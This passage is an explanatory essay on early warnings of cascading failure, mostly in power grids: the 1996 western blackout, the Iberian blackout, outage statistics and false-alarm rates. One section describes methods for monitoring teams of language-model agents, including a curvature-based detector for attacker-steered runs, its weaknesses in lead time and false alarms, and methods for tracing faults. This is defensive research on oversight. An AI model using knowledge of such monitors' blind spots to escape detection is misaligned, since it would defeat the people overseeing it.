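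The server in the earlier retry-storm example, which can answer 300 requests a second, also recovers more slowly as its load grows. After a half-second stall, too short for any request to time out, the queue clears in 0.5 seconds at a load of 150 requests a second, in 1 second at 200 and in 7 seconds at 280. An operator who timed these recoveries would see the server running out of spare capacity. But the slowdown would show up much too late to warn of a retry storm, because the server becomes vulnerable to one once the load passes 150, when it still recovers quickly from small stalls.

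### The test on the 1996 blackout

On 10 August 1996, the western North American grid broke apart and 7.5 million customers lost power. Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012), in *Predicting Critical Transitions From Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, asked whether a single stream of measurements could have given a warning.

Their method takes a two-minute window of readings, usually 30 a second, and subtracts slow trends such as the daily rise in demand. It then calculates the autocorrelation and variance of what remains, moves the window forward and tests whether both are rising. In a simulated grid with three generators, they increased the load by 21% to 27% a minute until the grid became unstable. They used 100 such runs to fit a formula for the time remaining and tested it on 20 more. The estimates over the last three minutes were good and improved as the collapse approached. But every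 run ended in collapse, so the test could not measure how often the formula would predict a collapse that didn't happen.

For the real blackout, they scanned about ten minutes of printed frequency charts from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Pacific Northwest. Autocorrelation and variance rose, and the formula would have predicted the blackout three minutes before the grid separated.

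That result no longer stands. In an erratum, Cotilla-Sanchez explains that Martin Hessler of the University of Münster reconstructed missing details about the charts from printed sources. The signal now most plausibly came from a different timescale, when operators were restoring the grid and reconnecting large hydroelectric generators. The simulations are unaffected, but the paper had no other test on a real grid.

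Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues (2014) later reported, in *Understanding Early Indicators of Critical Transitions in Power Systems From Autocorrelation Functions*, that the signals are strong enough to be useful only in some cases. The location of the instruments also matters. *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) uses a model of the network to decide how to combine readings from different places, which should make the signal clearer but means the method relies more on a model.

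Size may be a deeper problem, because most of the theory concerns systems with one important variable, and a grid has thousands. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with more dimensions, the signals may emerge only very close to the tipping point. Success on a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large network. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) presents a method that detected the approaching change in all 100 runs of a simulation, but the simulated system had just two stable states. In the example it describes, the alarm came when the control parameter reached 2.70, and the method forecast the tipping point at 3.19, when the true value was 3.08.

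### Failures that give no signal

Slowing down is a symptom of gradual loss of stability, but systems can fail in other ways. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists several, including a random fluctuation large enough to carry a stable system out of its normal state, a change in conditions too fast for the system to follow, and a single shock. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) concluded that some systems shift suddenly without slowing down, and that slowing down does not always lead to a shift.

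The loss of data centres in northern Virginia counts as a shock. The data centres' rule for counting voltage dips did not affect how the grid responded to small disturbances, so frequency and voltage could have looked identical with and without the rule until the third dip. The same is true of the hundred sites with a shared trigger. Many shared responses depend on a threshold, and statistics of small fluctuations reveal little about a threshold that no fluctuation has reached.

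An operator with a good model can calculate how large a shock the system would survive. Halekotte and Feudel (2020) describe a way to find the smallest single disturbance that knocks a network, such as an energy grid, out of its desired state. Repeating this calculation as conditions change would show whether the safety margin was shrinking, even while the measurements stayed steady. But the model would have to include the thresholds, which were the missing information in Virginia.

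### What past outages reveal about the next cascade

Ian Dobson, Paul Hines and other engineers study how cascades spread using utilities' records of when each power line goes out of service. They group outages that happen close together into one cascade and divide it into generations, starting with the first failures, then the failures that soon follow, and so on. The average number of further failures that each failure causes, λ, is the number of failures after the first generation divided by the total number of failures.

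If λ is constant and below 1, each initial failure leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − λ) failures, including itself. The chance of a large cascade rises much faster with λ than the average size does. Suppose the number of failures that each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. When λ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the average cascade grows from 2 failures to 5, but the chance that one failure grows to 20 or more rises from about 0.08% to about 5%, roughly a sixtyfold increase. An operator who watched only the average size of outages could therefore miss most of the increase in risk.

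A single value of λ can also mislead, because a grid gets weaker as a cascade proceeds. Suppose the records list 1,000 first failures, followed by 200 in the second generation, 60 in the third and 24 in the fourth. Overall, λ is 284 ÷ 1,284, or about 0.22. A constant λ of 0.22 would produce only 11 failures in the fourth generation, but there were 24 because λ rose from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 as the cascades went on.

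An *influence graph* adds detail about which failures lead to which. Each power line is a point, and an arrow from line A to line B gives the probability that B fails in the generation after A. Arrows can connect lines that are far apart, because power from a failed line can shift to distant lines. A cascade that seems to jump around the country may therefore be moving between neighbours in the graph. Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015) make this point in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*.

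The graph helps engineers choose what to upgrade. A line whose failure is followed by each of five other lines failing with 10% probability contributes much more to cascades than a line whose failure is followed by only one other, with 5% probability, even if the second line fails more often. *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data* (2019) builds such a graph from a utility's records to help reduce large cascades.

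However, a grid with 500 lines has 249,500 possible arrows between them, so even thousands of recorded outages leave most arrows without data. The records also describe the grid as it used to be. Outage records from before 2024 could not include a cluster of data centres disconnecting together if that cluster had never done so. Records that cover only lines also leave out lost demand.

Measures of present stress partly fill this gap. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2020) describes four that engineers can calculate quickly, even for a very large grid. For the western North American grid just before a major cascading blackout, they showed high stress, especially in the areas where the cascade developed. This is encouraging, but one blackout examined afterwards cannot show how often the measures are also high on days without a blackout. The magazine presents stress as necessary for a cascade,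 so high stress on a quiet day would not contradict that claim.

### Synchronised measurements

A phasor measurement unit records the size and timing of the voltage and current waves at one point on a power grid. Satellite signals synchronize the units' clocks, so engineers can compare readings taken at the same instant hundreds of kilometres apart. These comparisons directly address masking because they measure the system in a way no single site could.

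Agora Energiewende presents frequency readings from Málaga, Porto and Freiburg. During the first of the swings before the Iberian blackout, frequency moved most in Porto, out of step with Málaga. One instrument would have detected the swing, but finding which parts of the grid were moving against each other required comparing readings from different places.

The clocks have to be accurate. That swing repeated 0.631 times a second, so a clock error of a tenth of a second would shift one recorded wave against another by 23 degrees, enough to confuse an engineer looking for the source of the swing. Accurate clocks also help after a failure. When the grid around Minnesota broke up in June 1998, one utility recorded about 10,000 events, alarms and status changes. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events*, a few monitors with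 satellite timing were invaluable for putting events in order.

Before the Iberian blackout, operators acted on a warning sign, but their response shifted the danger from oscillation to voltage. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, they saw some oscillation in the morning, but none larger than 0.02 hertz until 12:03. They then damped the large swings, which raised the voltage.

*A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) has the same difficulty. It proposes a measure of how long a grid has before its generators fall out of step, and treats slowing recovery as a useful sign that needs no accurate model. But the paper notes that the Iberian grid crossed a voltage limit, which this measure does not cover, and leaves a version for voltage to future work. A control room would need a separate margin for each way the grid can fail, and a check that improving one margin does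 not reduce another.

### Curvature in a team of language models

Trouble in a team of language-model agents can be hard to notice while every message still looks reasonable. *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method for monitoring the pattern of communication as well as the text.

After each round of messages, a program converts every message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then draws a network in which the link from one agent to another is strong if the first agent's message is close in meaning to what the second said in the previous round. Messages that a reference model finds incoherent count for less. Next, the program calculates the curvature of each link between agents i and j:

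curvature = 1 − (W ÷ d)

d is the distance between the two agents, and W is the smallest average distance the program can get by pairing one agent's contacts with the other's. Suppose the agents are one link apart. If they have the same contacts, W is 0 and the curvature is 1, which may indicate an echo chamber. If every route between their contacts runs through the two agents, W is 3 and the curvature is −2. That link is a bottleneck, and an error that crosses it reaches a new part of the team.

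Neither pattern is bad in itself, because a team that is working well may also talk in a tight circle. Luo and colleagues therefore train a model on normal runs to predict the next round's messages and curvatures together. An alarm sounds when its prediction errors are unusually large.

They tested the method on about 4,000 synthetic runs, half of them normal, with 12 to 15 agents in each run. In some of the risky runs, an attacker steered the team, and in others the agents had ordinary difficulties such as limited memory, slow replies or too many roles. The table shows the average number of rounds of warning each method gave.

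| What the method used | Warning before trouble from an attack | Warning before ordinary trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 5.8 rounds | 0.4 rounds |
| Network structure without curvature | 7.2 rounds | 2.6 rounds |
| Curvature only | 7.4 rounds | 1.2 rounds |
| Text and curvature together | 10.2 rounds | 3.4 rounds |

The method that used only curvature raised a false alarm on 32% of healthy stretches of conversation chosen for their high curvature, compared with 7% for the combined method. Curvature still seems to contribute something of its own, since removing it from the combined method cut the average warning from 9.8 rounds to 4.9.

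The lead times are weaker evidence than they look, because Luo and colleagues count from the first alert after the trouble was introduced and ignore any earlier ones. A detector that raised an alarm in every round would therefore get the longest possible lead. The comparison is still informative because they applied the same rule to every method and set the alarm thresholds in advance, but a lead time means little without the false alarm rate in the same runs.

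The count ends when a message first contains an obvious violation. But the paper reports no such violations in the runs with ordinary difficulties, so it is unclear what event the 3.4 rounds lead up to. The researchers also say their simulator may not capture the delays and human involvement of real deployments. The method looks promising for slow, text-based work such as planning outages, but operators in a control room can't count on ten rounds of warning.

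### Tracing a fault back to an agent

When a team of agents fails, small early errors that spread between agents obscure the cause, according to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026). To find the cause, researchers usually look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have let the task succeed.

In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace a failure backwards from the step where it became visible, following the information that each step used. They note where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where it was corrected. They also look for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This narrows the possible causes to at most four, and a language model judges whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed.

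The method found the right step in 32.8% of 58 failed runs from a hand-built team and in 50.0% of 126 runs from automatically assembled teams. It named the right agent in 74.1% and 66.7% of those runs, respectively. Its step-finding results are the best published on that benchmark, but on the smaller set it beat the previous best method by only two runs. Many earlier methods still handle long records poorly, according to *DCFA* (2026).

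Failures can be traced to the agent and step that caused them much more accurately with complete records. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with records of everything each agent had received and written. With complete records and the task's correct answer, the better of two techniques identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With the agents' outputs alone, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy only to 33.3%. Even the human experts who labelled the failures often disagreed at first about which step was at fault.

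Both studies relied on models that were no longer current by December 2026, so newer ones may do better. Better models would still leave a more basic mismatch with masking, because a search for the decisive error assumes that some step was wrong. In the race that deleted Amazon's database address, a slow program copied an old plan and a fast one cleaned up after it. Both programs were following their rules, though either could have prevented the outage by acting differently. A tracer limited to the earliest decisive step would probably pick out the slow program, and an engineer who fixed only that program's speed would leave the race in place. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents and covers why each failed as well as when, which is closer to what an investigator needs, but it still looks for agents at fault.

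### Eighty-eight false alarms a year

Suppose a program checks a grid every hour and raises a false alarm on 1% of checks. It makes 8,760 checks a year, so it raises about 88 false alarms. If one real event happens each year and the program always catches it, only about one alarm in 89 is real. If the event happens once in ten years, about one alarm in 880 is real.

With one event a year, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of all alarms to be true. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut a 1% rate to 0.01% only if false alarms were independent. A hot afternoon or a faulty sensor lasts more than an hour, and if half of all false alarms continue into the next check, the rule still leaves about 44 false alarms a year. Combining autocorrelation with variance has the same problem when both come from the same readings.

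Many false alarms can be acceptable if each response causes little expense or disruption. Acting on all 89 alarms is worthwhile if it prevents an event more than 89 times as harmful as one response. Starting a spare generator might meet this condition, but disconnecting a city would not. The calculation doesn't account for people ceasing to pay attention to alarms that are nearly always false. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues recommend using a grid's own history to set the alarm level, based on how many false alarms and missed events its operators can tolerate.

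Looking only at past disasters makes a warning sign seem more reliable than it is. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) simulated systems that never became less stable but occasionally collapsed by chance. The runs that collapsed were more likely to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand. A researcher who studied only those runs would wrongly conclude that the signals had predicted a loss of stability. Blackout investigators also select cases that ended in collapse.

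A fair test of a warning sign also needs cases where nothing went wrong. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared temperature records from honeybee hives that later collapsed with records from hives that survived. Their models of a colony do slow down before collapse, and the expected trends appeared in the real data. But the trends separated the two groups poorly, and a simple fall in average temperature did slightly better. Beehives are very different from power grids, but the design of the test would transfer easily. An operator could run any proposed signal on records from several years of ordinary days and count the false alarms.

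Some results are more encouraging. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) studied a laboratory device that can start producing loud, self-sustaining sound, and found no false warnings in the runs it checked where the sound never started. But such a device has far fewer sources of random variation than a grid with millions of customers.

### Who can see the whole?

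Most of these methods assume that one analyst has all the data. The expert panel's factual report on the Iberian blackout drew on more than 300 gigabytes of data from transmission operators, local networks and electricity producers, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Nobody had all of that data on the day of the blackout. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) lists limited observability among the causes the expert panel identified.

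Outsiders had much less data. Lara, Kroposki and colleagues did not have access to the operators' official measurements for *April 28th 2025 Iberian Blackout*, so they used two hours of frequency readings from across Europe and voltage readings from instruments in Portugal and Italy. Outsiders can record frequency themselves because it is nearly the same everywhere on a grid. Voltage differs from place to place, and the readings that mattered most belonged to the companies whose plants were disconnecting.

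Cloud companies own most of their data, but they can still miss a grey failure, which can pass every internal health check while customers see errors. Where owners can't share their records, they may still be able to share totals, as in Kohli's scheme for investment platforms. Totals would reveal many agents acting together but wouldn't help trace a fault to its source. Chen and colleagues' results suggest how much an investigator loses when each company shares only its agents' outputs.

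### Is there time to act?

Blackouts typically unfold over tens of seconds or minutes, according to EPRI Journal (2025), and the Iberian one was faster. A person can't analyse a new problem in that time, so any response has to be automatic or planned in advance. Slowing down is more useful as a warning sign over hours, when demand is creeping up or lines are out for repair. The faster conditions change, the shorter the warning, as the experiments in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* showed.

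Extra time helps operators only if they can act. In the 1998 breakup around Minnesota, 44 minutes passed between the lightning strike that disconnected the first major line and the one that disconnected the second. Operators knew they had to reconnect the first line, but an automatic lock prevented this while the voltages at its two ends were more than 40 degrees out of phase. They apparently got the difference to within one or two degrees of that limit. According to PNNL's review, overriding the lock would have been fully justified, but the operators had no way to do it.

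Two failures in July 1996 show that a warning's usefulness depends on how people respond to it. On 2 July, a tree caused a short circuit on a line from a power plant in Wyoming, and a faulty relay wrongly disconnected the line beside it. About 24 seconds later the outage began to cascade, and the western grid broke into five parts. The next day, apparently the same tree caused the same fault, and the same relay failed again. By then operators had reduced the limit on power flowing to California from 4,800 to 4,000 MW, and a generator near Boise was back in service. When the voltage fell, operators stopped the collapse by disconnecting 600 MW of customer demand around Boise.

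The failure of 2 July had also exposed faulty relays that wrongly shut down generators at the McNary power plant on the Columbia River. Operators had more than five weeks to act on that warning. On 10 August the same relays failed again and shut down all 13 generators running at the plant. The grid began to break apart 75 seconds later.
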